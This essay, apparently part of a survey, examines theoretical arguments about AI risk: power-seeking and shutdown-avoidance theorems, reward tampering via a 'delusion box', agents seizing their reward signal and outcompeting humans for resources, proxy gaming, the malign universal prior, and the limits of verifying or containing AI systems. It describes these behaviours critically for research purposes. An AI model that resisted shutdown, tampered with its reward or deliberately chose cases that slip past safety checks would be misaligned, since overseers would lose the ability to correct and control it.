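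The bias against chance illustrates this. Suppose action A has one certain outcome, B and C each have two equally likely outcomes, and all five outcomes are different. If the agent's utilities for these outcomes are independent draws from the same bell curve, it chooses A about 37% of the time instead of a third. A's utility varies more than the average utility of B's or C's two outcomes, so it is more often the highest of the three.

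Even the bias towards preserving desires is disputed. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Gallow and Turner's group disagree about survival partly because they count different things. Gallow's agent has desires about complete ways the world could turn out. The world can continue in many ways after an agent shuts down, so shutdown covers many of these possibilities rather than a single end state.

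Thorstad shows how much the result depends on this choice. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland has nine end states and the outside world has three, the argument that gave a 3/4 probability of avoiding shutdown now gives a 3/4 probability of entering Dreamland.

Defenders could accept this result, but then designers would have an easy way to make agents safe. They could instead say that a capable agent would see that the nine states are much the same. In that case, the number of states doesn't determine what the agent wants, and the argument about shutdown is weaker too.

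A better defence is that people want AI systems to achieve things in the outside world, such as curing a disease or running a company. A system with a goal like that gains nothing by counting sheep, and usually has to stay on to finish the job. This is a good argument for expecting some resistance to shutdown, unless the system also cares about letting people stop it. But it relies on knowing what people want from AI, so it is closer to Omohundro's original reasoning than to a count of all possible goals.

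### Goals produced by training

Developers do not choose reward functions at random. Thorstad illustrates the problem with the counting argument by imagining a person who could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. If the true moral values of these actions were shuffled among them, most of the resulting assignments would favour harming her, but that is no reason to expect a reasonably moral person to harm her. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking.

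The counting argument gives every goal equal weight, a weakness it shares with the no-free-lunch theorems, which give every possible world equal weight. Anyone who rejects equal weights when sceptics use them against machine learning should also hesitate to use them for goals. If training favours simple goals, for instance, most rearrangements of a simple reward function may be too complicated for training to be likely to produce them.

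Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to answer this objection in 2023. They considered only goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assumed that the agent learns one of these at random. They proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, such an agent is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This is the strongest formal reply, because training cannot test every situation and many goals may fit the rewards it gives. But the result still depends on an assumption about which of those goals the agent learns.

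The linking assumption is uncertain for another reason. Turner has argued that rewards change a network during training without necessarily becoming what it aims for. He and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would nevertheless produce different internal goals. If they are wrong, we can't infer from a count of reward functions how common different goals would be among trained systems.

Small experiments provide some evidence that training can go wrong. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that trained systems may have somewhat undesirable goals, but points out that this would be true even of a system that slightly overvalues green tea. He argues that these simple cases fall far short of showing that an agent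 would sacrifice humanity to achieve its goals, and that broader training should make large errors less likely.

He also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is good evidence that a model can recognise why taking its goal literally would be monstrous. It is weaker evidence about what the model would do with real power, because a system with the goal of disempowering people would have good reason to give the same answer.

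## Does the theory predict that a capable agent will game or seize its reward?

The power-seeking theorems count possible goals. An agent that works for reward has one particular goal, which it may be able to achieve more easily by taking control of the reward itself. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave four ideal agents, all variants of AIXI, a way to alter their own inputs, and argued that three of them would use it.

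### The delusion box

The delusion box sits between the environment and the agent. In each round the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box, which can replace any observation before the agent receives it. The box stands for any shortcut that lets the agent alter its own inputs, such as reprogramming the hardware that issues the reward.

The reinforcement-learning agent, which maximises its total reward, uses the box to set its reward to the maximum of 1 in every round. It doesn't need to be certain that the box works. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will start using the box by the time it thinks the box is more than two-thirds likely to exist.

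The goal-seeking agent succeeds when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and it prefers to succeed sooner. If the goal is to see a completed jigsaw, the agent programs the box to show one. The prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its next observation correctly, so it makes the box produce something trivial, such as an endless row of 0s.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent mostly leaves the box alone. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can and learns nothing from observations it has written itself.

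Ring and Orseau call these results arguments, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) also says that they are not complete proofs. The result for the reward-maximiser is still hard to dispute, because such an agent maximises only the number it receives, and the box supplies the highest one.

An agent that did nothing but give itself rewards of 1 would be useless but harmless. It becomes dangerous if something could interrupt those rewards. Ring and Orseau therefore also let the environment rewrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, where the only other possible program always sets the agent's inputs to 0, the best reward-maximiser behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to keep its own program intact. A goal-seeking agent might look for a safe place before using the box to feed itself rewards, and they suggest that it could reach safety by hiding, negotiating or eliminating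 threats.

They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. Such an agent behaves as intended, but its definition gives it no reason to spare people if it could learn more by harming them.

As a different remedy, *Model-based Utility Functions* proposes calculating utility from the agent's model of the world instead of its observations. An agent built this way would know that the box changes the picture and leaves the jigsaw in pieces. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) considers similar designs, including one in which the agent judges every plan by its current reward function. A cleaning robot with this design would give a low score to a plan to rewrite its reward function and leave the floor dirty. But it might also stop its designers from correcting a mistake in that function.

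These designs work only if someone can state the goal in terms that the agent can check using its model. Nobody knows how to do that for most of what people want from AI, so developers send rewards and leave the agent to work out what earned them.

### Can an agent tell what its reward means?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an agent can never fully work this out. Suppose a screen shows a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how well things are going for people. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent could form two hypotheses:

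- **The world hypothesis:** the reward is the number on the screen.
- **The signal hypothesis:** the reward is whatever number the camera sees.

The two hypotheses fit all the ordinary data equally well. To tell them apart, the agent can hold a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the screen shows 0.6. The world hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6, and the signal hypothesis predicts 1. The agent receives 1 because the camera delivers the reward. Any test that separates the signal from the world will also support the signal hypothesis.

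The agent may try this even if it thinks the signal hypothesis is unlikely. As with the untried lever, a small chance of a lasting gain can outweigh the reward lost in one test. Suppose the agent gives the signal hypothesis a probability of 0.1, the screen usually shows 0.6, and the agent loses 0.1 in missed work by running the test. If the hypothesis is true, the agent gains 0.4 in every remaining round. The expected gain is therefore 0.04 per round, so the test is worthwhile with 3 or more rounds left.

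Once the agent knows that the signal is what counts, it has a reason to protect the signal. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes this as an incentive to gain arbitrary power. People might take the card away, and every extra guard or spare generator makes an interruption slightly less likely. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the agent in the 2022 argument eventually outcompetes people for energy and leaves them none for growing food.

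### The assumptions behind the argument

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne rely on six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of hypotheses about its environment.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the world hypothesis and against the signal hypothesis.
4. Testing the difference costs little under either hypothesis.
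5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with a rich enough set of actions can probably find a way to do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent if winning is possible.

The assumptions about hypotheses and rational learning are close to what people mean by an advanced agent. Whether the assumption about possible achievements holds depends on what the agent can do. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System* points out that it fails for a system with only a few restricted actions, but that internet access would open up many complex ones. The assumption about winning a contest matters only if people notice in time to resist, and other AI systems might help them.

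The assumption about bias is among the most disputed, because training might strongly favour the world hypothesis. But the bias would have to be very strong to protect people from a patient agent. If the agent in the example gave the signal hypothesis a probability of one in a million, the test would still be worthwhile with more than 250,000 rounds left.

The argument also depends on the premise that the agent chooses its actions in order to receive reward. This is true of AIXI by definition, but it may not be true of a trained network.

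### Does training by reward produce an agent that wants reward?

Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, argued in 2022 that a capable agent need not game or seize its reward. In the usual training methods, reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the agent's network. After a high reward, the program strengthens whatever computations produced the preceding actions. The network may never observe the number and need not represent it.

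Suppose developers train a robot to fetch coffee, and a person presses a button to reward it each time. Training strengthens the habits that led to fetching coffee, but it doesn't strengthen button-pressing if the robot never pressed the button itself during training. When the robot later gets the chance to press it, what it does depends on what it has come to care about, which could be coffee, pleasing the person, the button or something else. Similarly, a person may correctly predict that a drug would feel wonderful, and refuse it because it would change what they care about.

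This objection invalidates the inference from AIXI to trained networks, but it does not show that networks will ignore reward. If a robot happens to press the button during training, the program will strengthen that behavior too. And when developers train one system on thousands of different tasks, a habit of working out what the grader will reward helps in all of them, whereas a tendency to seek coffee helps in only a few. Developers caught systems gaming their rewards in 2026, which fits this worry, but a system can learn a particular trick without having reward as its goal.

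### When can a proxy be gamed?

An agent can also go wrong without touching the reward signal, if the reward measures the wrong thing. For example, an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. The points were a proxy, an objective that stands in for what the designer wants. Several theorems concern what happens when a proxy differs from the designer's goal.

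In 2022, Joar Skalse and colleagues called a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true objective. Suppose a robot works a ten-hour day. Its owner values an hour of cleaning at 2 in the kitchen and 1 in the bathroom, but the proxy counts an hour in either room as 1.

| Robot's day | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours in the kitchen, 5 idle | 5 | 10 |
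| 6 hours in the bathroom, 4 idle | 6 | 6 |
| 10 hours in the bathroom | 10 | 10 |
| 10 hours in the kitchen | 10 | 20 |

Switching from the day in the first row to the one below it raises the proxy and lowers the true value, so this proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every proxy is hackable if the agent can choose any policy, including ones that involve chance. The only exceptions are proxies that rank all policies exactly as the true objective does, and cases where the proxy or the true objective gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it leads to each situation. Outside these exceptions, the proxy and the true objective weight situations differently enough that some small change in policy raises one sum and lowers the other.

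The result changes if the agent has only a finite list of policies. If the robot could only idle all day, clean the bathroom all day or clean the kitchen all day, the proxy would never give the worse of two options a higher score, although it would score the two kinds of cleaning equally. Skalse and colleagues showed that for any finite list of policies, some informative proxy is safe in this sense.

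Their theorem does not measure how much harm a hackable proxy does. A robot that maximised the proxy in the example would clean for all ten hours and achieve a true value of at least 10, far better than idling.

### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out?

In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found conditions under which the harm has no limit. In their model, people value several features of the world that draw on the same limited resources, and the proxy includes only some of these features. An agent that keeps increasing the proxy's value will eventually take resources away from every feature the proxy leaves out.

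Suppose a hospital has 10 units of staff time to divide between treating patients, which the proxy counts, and follow-up care, which it doesn't. The true value is the natural logarithm of the time spent on treatment plus the natural logarithm of the time spent on follow-up. At the start, 3 units are unused.

| Treatment (the proxy) | Follow-up care | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.2 |
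| 9 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.3 |

Raising the proxy helps at first, because it puts idle staff to work. After that, it does increasing damage for shrinking gains. An early test would have made the proxy look good.

Both the shared resources and the unlimited loss are necessary for this result. If better treatment did not use up time for follow-up care, there would be no trade-off. If losing all follow-up care were bad but not infinitely bad, as with many real goods, the harm would be limited too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that people can do better by updating the proxy as the agent works, which requires that the agent let them.

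### Why behaviour does not reveal preferences

A machine could infer what people want by watching what they do, which would avoid the need to write down a proxy. This is difficult because people make mistakes. Someone who eats cake while on a diet may want the cake more than the diet, or may want the diet more but lack willpower. The machine has to separate what a person wants from how the person makes decisions.

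One might hope that the simplest explanation would be the right one. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that simplicity is not enough. Suppose the shortest program for a person's behaviour is *n* bits long. Any full account of the person's wants and way of deciding is also enough to compute the behaviour, so no account can be much shorter than *n* bits. But some absurd accounts are almost exactly that short:

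- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do precisely what they do.
- The person always makes the worst possible choice, and wants the opposite of what they do.
- The person wants nothing and acts by reflex.

Each of these adds only a few bits to the program for the behaviour. A realistic account is probably longer, because it has to describe the person's wants separately from weaknesses such as forgetfulness and temptation. Favouring simple explanations would therefore not lead a machine to the realistic one, and a machine that chose a wrong one could do almost the worst possible thing by the person's real standards.

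The theorem covers a machine that has only behaviour and a preference for simplicity to work from, even with unlimited data. People understand one another because they also assume, for example, that others usually mean what they say and rarely choose what they most dislike. Developers can build in assumptions like these, but they cannot get them from the behaviour itself.

### How hard can anyone push an imperfect objective?

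Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) uses it to argue for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI.

The argument starts with the gap between a training objective and the system that training produces. A finite network can't represent every possible function, the training data are a limited sample of the situations the system will meet, and developers stop training before it reaches the best solution. The system satisfies its objective perfectly only if all three sources of error are zero, which never happens in practice. The objective is also a proxy for what the developers intended, which is a second reason the system differs from their intention.

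Whether the difference matters under strong optimisation depends on how often very large errors occur. Suppose a developer chooses the candidate system with the highest score, and each score is the system's true value plus an error. Suppose also that true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the errors follow the same curve, the highest-scoring of 100 candidates has an expected true value of about 1.8, and the highest-scoring of 10,000 has about 2.7, so more selection continues to help.

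Now suppose one candidate in 1,000 has an error between 100 and 1,000. Among 10,000 candidates, about ten will have such an error, and the one with the largest error will win. Its true value will be about average, so the developer gains almost nothing from the search. If the largest errors also tend to come with low true values, searching further makes the selected candidate worse.

El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka proved results of this kind for particular families of probability distributions. In the worst cases, the expected true value falls without limit as optimisation gets stronger. Maier and colleagues argue, without extending those proofs, that nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose system, so nobody can measure how often large errors occur or find the point where optimisation starts to do harm. They consider the harmful case a plausible default because a proxy leaves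 so much unconstrained. They add the premise that agents seek power, and conclude that continued optimisation is liable to end in loss of control.

Their reasons for caution are good, but they only weakly support a claim about what happens by default. We can't know that large errors are common if nobody can measure them. Trained systems are never perfect, but this is little evidence of large errors, since a system that misses its objective by a tiny amount is also imperfect. Imperfect training might even help by stopping a system before it exploits the worst flaws in a proxy. They propose doing this deliberately, by ending training early or restricting the size of the network, but they don't show how to choose a limit without knowing where the danger begins.

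### Reasoners inside the universal prior

Removing the reward and the proxy leaves a system that only predicts. Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that even Solomonoff induction might be unsafe to rely on. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, which Mark Xu published in 2020, expands on the argument. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The universal prior gives some weight to every computable universe, including simple ones in which intelligent life evolves.
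2. Some of the beings there might want to influence other universes. They could work out that somebody elsewhere uses the universal prior to make important decisions.
3. They simulate many such worlds and send out the observations that a predictor in each one would see.
4. A program that describes their universe and points to the right simulation then fits the predictor's data as well as the true explanation does.
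5. At an important moment, the beings change what they send. If the predictor gives their program enough weight, it makes the forecast they want.

The beings exist only within a hypothesis, but the predictor's forecast would affect our world. Solomonoff induction can make only a limited number of mistakes, and it would discard the beings' program after the first false forecast, but someone might already have acted on that forecast by then.

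The argument depends on whether the beings' program is shorter than the true explanation. Suppose it takes 300 bits to pick out one particular camera from all the places in our universe where observations might come from, but only 200 bits to pick it out from the places where somebody makes important decisions. Beings who simulate only decision-makers save 100 bits. If it takes 90 bits to describe their universe and find the simulation, their program is 10 bits shorter than the true explanation and gets about 1,000 times as much weight. If it takes 110 bits, their program is 10 bits longer, and the true explanation gets about 1,000 times as much weight as theirs.

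Cohen and Hutter reply in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that the beings are an unnecessary complication. If worlds with important decisions in them can be described briefly, a program can use that description directly and save the bits needed to specify the beings, their motives and their simulations. They add that if the explanation involving the beings were simpler, we should believe it about our own lives.

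Cole Wyeth, who defends AIXI against many of its critics, was also sceptical at first, but he takes the argument more seriously in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). The universal prior doesn't favour data from the surroundings of a thinking being over data from inside a star. We know that anything making predictions about our universe must be part of it, so we don't need a hypothesis about other beings to explain why we find ourselves on an inhabited planet. That knowledge isn't built into Solomonoff induction, and a universe full of intelligent life might supply a short description of where to look for the data. Wyeth cannot tell whether this would save enough bits for the argument to work.

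He also lists what the beings would need. Their universe must be simple, and life must evolve in it fairly quickly, because specifying a very late time takes more bits. They must care about influencing universes they can never visit, have enough computing power to simulate them, and perhaps coordinate with rivals who are trying the same thing. They also lose credibility each time an important moment passes without interference. Wyeth finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument, but he guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

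Real predictors also have limited computing time. A reply in the discussion of *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* accepts that a hostile hypothesis would therefore have to contain a more efficient method of prediction than the predictor running it, but holds that such differences in efficiency are common. No theorem about the universal prior establishes whether a trained network could contain a hostile reasoner of this kind, because that depends on training.

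### The case for imitation

Cohen and Hutter helped build the case that advanced reward-seeking agents are dangerous, but they think a system trained only to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they had it. A system that gained such control and let everyone die would be an extremely poor imitation of a person. Because training pushes an imitator towards behaviour indistinguishable from a human's, Cohen and Hutter put the burden of proof on those who expect a catastrophe.

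They answer six arguments to the contrary, including Christiano's. Another comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who suggested that a very good predictor might need an internal routine to decide what to think about. The routine's goal would be accurate prediction, and it might notice that it could predict better if it first took over the world's computers.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the routine would have to believe that its choices affect the outside world. Until a computation finishes, its steps normally have no visible effect outside the computer. The routine can therefore explain all its observations with a model in which its choices affect only the computation, and this model is much simpler than one that also connects each choice to events on Earth. The routine may know a great deal about the Earth, because that knowledge helps it predict people, but still have no reason to believe it can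 act there. Hardware faults could in principle let a computation affect the world directly, but the routine would have no reason to look for them. Accurate prediction is also a short-term goal, which makes a long effort to gain power less useful.

This is a strong reply to the story about a hidden planner, as long as the routine prefers the simpler model. The basic argument is weaker in situations that no person has faced. Thousands of imitations might run together, much faster than people, and control systems no individual has ever controlled. Records of human behaviour contain little evidence about what people would do in that position, and some of what they show about people with great power is not reassuring. An imitator also makes errors, like any trained system, and one rare error could matter more than good average performance.

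In 2022, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne included imitation among the ways to avoid the reward problem and discussed their concerns about that approach. Developers first train language models to predict text that people wrote, which is close to imitation, but they usually then train them further with rewards. The argument that imitation is safe does not cover that second stage, so it applies to fewer systems than it might seem to.

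## Can it be proved that a given AI system is safe?

Engineers can prove that some programs never take a precisely defined harmful action, but no method can do this for every safe program. The theorem that establishes this limit is much too weak to show that nobody could contain a superintelligence, although some computer scientists have drawn that conclusion from it.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that, for any non-trivial property of behaviour, no program can decide whether each possible program has it. A property of behaviour depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Outputs 7 for at least one input" is a non-trivial property of behaviour. "Is under 1,000 characters long" describes a program's text rather than its behaviour, and a computer can check it by counting.

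No test can tell, for every program, whether it outputs 7 for at least one input. Given any computation, someone could write a program that runs it, discards the result and then outputs 7. This program outputs 7 exactly when the computation stops, so the test would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

The same construction works for any other non-trivial property. If a program that runs forever without any output lacks the property, the new program should finish the computation and then behave like a program that has it. If the silent program has the property, the new program should instead end by behaving like one that lacks it.

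### A perfect test for harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, applied this reasoning to AI, and a journal published their paper in 2021. They suppose that a program called Harm can always tell whether running a given program on a given input would harm people:

1. Take any program T and any input I. Running T on I in isolation harms nobody.
2. Write a second program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I and, if that finishes, does something harmful.
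3. HaltHarm harms people exactly when T stops on I.
4. Harm could therefore reveal whether T stops, for every T and I. No program can do that, so Harm cannot exist.

Pérez-Acle (2026) gives an example in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. A program searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture about even numbers and, if it finds one, opens a safe that it is forbidden to open. Anyone who proved that this program is safe would have proved the conjecture. Mathematicians know of no exception below 4 × 10^18, so running the program as a test would reveal nothing wrong.

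Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine containable if some strategy stops it from acting when it would harm people and lets it act otherwise. They assume that such a machine could run any program on any input, and conclude that containment is impossible even in principle. They also reject formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, because it works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They expect a superintelligence to need a general programming language and to take the state of the world as its input.

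Alfonseca and colleagues' proof is sound, but their title overstates the result. By their definition, a containment strategy fails if it ever blocks a harmless action. Most people would call a machine contained if a guard blocked everything harmful, even if it also blocked some harmless things, and the theorem does not rule out such a guard. A guard that blocked everything would be safe but useless, so the practical problem is how much useful work a safe guard can let through. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety, and that computability theory cannot settle whether a superintelligence would be as safe in practice as those programs.

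### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The theorem shows that no general test for harm exists. It does not support the claim that nobody can verify a particular system or that nobody can build a safe one, though people sometimes read it that way.

Whether one program does harm on one input is a yes-or-no question, so either the program "print yes" or the program "print no" answers it correctly. The difficulty is finding out which, and for many programs the answer can be proved.

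Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, accept that someone might prove a single agent safe, but they describe two complications. The first is an agent that runs whatever program the user supplies and then, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. No algorithm can tell which inputs make this agent dangerous. The agent as a whole is still easy to recognize as unsafe, because some programs obviously finish.

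The second complication is that any method that never wrongly certifies an agent must fail to certify some safe ones. Franco and Gershenson construct an agent that keeps checking whether the method has certified it, making a harmless request if it has not and a dangerous one if it has. Certifying this agent would therefore be wrong, so the method never does, and the agent stays harmless for ever. But anyone who knows that the method never wrongly certifies an agent can follow this argument and conclude that this one is safe, so a different method can certify it.

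Some very simple programs can be proved safe, which disproves the claim that nobody can build safe systems. Pérez-Acle describes programs with only two instructions, one to load a number and one to return it. A checker can recognise these programs from their text, and none of them can open the safe. They are not useful, however, so the important question is how much a system can do while remaining simple enough to check.

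### Systems built to be checked

A gatekeeper must admit the programs that people need and reject all the harmful ones. It may reject any others, so it does not have to classify every program. Pérez-Acle proves that a gatekeeper can meet these requirements and always reach a verdict exactly when some checkable set contains all the needed programs and no harmful ones.

Some existing tools accept only programs that can be proved safe. The eBPF verifier, which screens small extensions to an operating system's core, rejects any it cannot prove safe, including some that are safe. With proof-carrying code, whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof, which the recipient's computer checks. This could suit programs written by an AI system, because the recipient would have to trust the checker but not the AI system.

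Cautious rules reject some safe machines. Pérez-Acle tested the crudest rule, which accepts a machine only if it contains no forbidden operation, on every possible machine of a few very small sizes. It accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states but only 47.3% of those with five, though better rules would accept more.

The wording of a requirement also affects what can be confirmed. If a program breaks the rule "never open the safe", watching it for long enough will reveal the violation, but no kind of checkable evidence can confirm compliance for every program that keeps the rule. For "answer every customer eventually", neither compliance nor violation can always be confirmed, because a missing answer may just be late. Pérez-Acle advises writing requirements about something the program visibly does, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts.

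Hard cases were rare among randomly generated programs. Pérez-Acle drew 2.2 million such programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe, and running each for 128 steps exposed every program known to be unsafe. Random programs are a poor guide to what a capable agent might write, because an agent trying to get past the check would deliberately choose hard cases.

Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems that always halt and come with proofs. According to Pérez-Acle, they study restricted designs with inputs of fixed length, where exact evaluation is possible. If a program always halts, a checker can learn what it does on one input by running it, but this doesn't establish that the program is safe on every input. Suppose a program accepts any number *n*, runs some computation for *n* steps, and does harm only if the computation finishes in that time. The program always halts, but it is harmless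 on every input only if the computation never stops, so a general method for deciding whether such programs are safe would have to solve the halting problem. Fixing the length of the input leaves a finite number of cases. However, an input of 1,000 bits allows 2^1,000 of them, too many to run one by one, so builders would need a proof that covers them all at once.

Restrictions must also cover everything the system can run. Franco and Gershenson point out that a list of approved tools gives little protection if one of them is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, because the agent can pass it a dangerous program as data. They add that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. If a system can build a successor, the proof must also cover the successor, which is where the Löbian obstacle arises.

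The hardest part may be specifying what to prove. These theorems define harm as a precise event, such as opening the safe. A proof that a chatbot never deletes a file does not cover advice that leads a person to delete it. To prove that a system never harms anyone, engineers would need a mathematical definition of harm and an accurate model of the people and surroundings the system affects. Without these, they can still prove narrower claims, such as that a program cannot reach the internet.

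### Finite machines

Real computers have limited memory, which makes both safety and halting decidable in principle. A time limit also makes both decidable, because a checker can run the program until the time is up.

The difficulty is how long the check takes. Suppose a program may run for an hour, and a checker is meant to predict without error whether it will open the safe in that time. Someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker answers well before the hour is up, the program has time to do this, and the prediction is wrong. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must therefore take about as long on some programs as running them in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do no damage. A faster checker must sometimes make mistakes or give no answer.

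Franco and Gershenson obtain a similar result for agents with a limited memory of recent events. If the memory holds 20 entries and each has 10 possible values, there are 10^20 possible memories. An agent could pass through all of them before repeating any, and be dangerous with only one of them. A verifier that can only observe the agent's responses would have to test them all, which would take more than 3,000 years at a billion a second. Even with the agent's full description, deciding whether it is safe is PSPACE-complete and therefore NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that handles every case.

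These worst-case results do not show that a particular agent is hard to verify, and a designer can avoid agents that pass through every possible memory state. Checking a short stretch of behaviour is also much easier. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an efficient check that can reveal whether an agent is safe over a fixed, finite number of steps, without disclosing a company's model or its users' records. The check gives no assurance about later steps. It is consistent with the other results because 100 steps take little time to simulate, while 2^100 steps take far too long.

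### Agreeing on many objectives

The computer scientist Aran Nayebi asks instead how much communication people and AI systems need to agree on what people want. His model in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) has *N* participants, including people and AI systems, and *M* objectives. Each participant starts with private information and beliefs and uses these to estimate the value of each objective. The participants exchange messages and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They have agreed when, with probability at least 1 − δ, their estimates for every objective are within a small margin ε of one another.

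The model builds on Robert Aumann's theorem that two Bayesians who start with the same prior and know each other's current estimates cannot go on disagreeing. Nayebi drops the assumption of a shared prior and counts the messages needed to reach agreement.

Nayebi proved that, for some objectives, any method of reaching agreement takes at least a constant times *M* × *N*² × log(1/ε) bits, where *M* is the number of objectives, *N* is the number of participants, and ε is the allowed error. In the example behind the proof, each participant holds a private number, and the value of an objective depends on the sum of these numbers. One participant needs about 6 bits to estimate another's contribution to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. Nayebi multiplies this by the number of pairs of participants and the number of objectives.

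The factor of *N*² seems too high, because adding up the pairs counts the same message many times. With 100 participants there are 4,950 pairs, or nearly 30,000 bits per objective. But everyone could send their number to one participant, who would add them up and send back the total. At about 15 bits per message, that takes only about 3,000 bits. The argument still shows that the number of bits needed grows at least in proportion to the number of participants and the number of objectives.

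Growth in proportion to *M* is not much of a barrier by itself. For one person and one AI system, a million objectives at 6 bits each would take up less than a megabyte. The bound becomes prohibitive only when the number of objectives is astronomical, as it might be if someone tried to list what people want in every possible situation.

Nayebi's most dramatic figures are upper bounds. They give a number of steps that is enough for his method, but a faster method could exist. For one person, one AI system and one objective, his bound on the number of messages grows in proportion to *D*, the number of possible states of the world that matter to the task. If 100 yes-or-no facts describe the state, *D* is about 10^30. For participants with limited computing power who must pass for perfect Bayesians, he calculates a number of steps that has 26 billion digits. That figure is for a task with only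 one possible state, where there is nothing to learn, so the bound must be extremely loose.

In his talk *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) bases his advice on the principle that if something is inefficient even for ideal agents, developers should avoid it with real ones. He recommends aligning systems on fewer objectives, passing their output through a narrower set of tasks, and training them on human preferences so that they start with beliefs closer to people's. He also wants oversight to focus on the situations where mistakes would be most serious. If one situation in a million leads to disaster, 10,000 random tests have a 99% chance of missing it.

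The advice is sensible, but much of it does not depend on the bounds. The principle holds for lower bounds, but an upper bound does not show that a task is inefficient. Close agreement also matters more for some tasks than others. Nayebi contrasts making a sandwich with running a nuclear power plant, and notes that people disagree most of the time without ending civilisation.

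## Do results about ideal agents hold for today's neural networks?

A theorem about AIXI applies to a trained network only if the network resembles AIXI in the ways the proof relies on. Most arguments about risk assume three similarities: that the network predicts roughly as Solomonoff induction would, that it has a model of how its actions change the world, and that it chooses actions to achieve some goal. Any of these could be true without the others. The evidence for the first is good for average predictions but weak for rare situations, and a theorem supports the second. The third has the least support, although the arguments about power and reward depend on it most.

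### Teaching a network to imitate Solomonoff induction

Nobody can run Solomonoff induction, but researchers can train a network to imitate it through meta-learning, which means training on so many different tasks that the network learns how to learn new ones. For example, a network can be trained to predict millions of short sequences from many different sources, without labels showing which source produced each sequence. It can do well only by inferring the source from the opening symbols. With ideal training, it would make the same predictions as a Bayesian who knows how common each source is. If the sources are random programs on a universal machine, one that can run any program, those predictions are the same as Solomonoff induction's.

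Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, tried this with five kinds of network in three sizes. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, stopped each program after 1,000 steps, and kept at most 256 symbols of output. Each network trained on about 64 million sequences.

Nobody can calculate the ideal predictions for such data, so the researchers compared the networks with a rough benchmark based on the length of the program that generated each sequence. Every kind of network beat the benchmark without seeing the programs. Larger networks did better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict. In a separate test on simpler sources, the largest transformer matched context tree weighting, which gives the best possible predictions for those sources and is the method used in the game-playing approximation of AIXI.

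Training on random programs gave transformers only a small gain in accuracy on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. They also failed on sequences four times as long as those in training, though an older recurrent design did better. The proof that this training leads to Solomonoff induction assumes unlimited data, a network that can represent the ideal predictor, and a training method that can find it. Grau-Moya and colleagues call the last two assumptions unrealistic and say they cannot guarantee that their networks are universal.

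### Compression as a test

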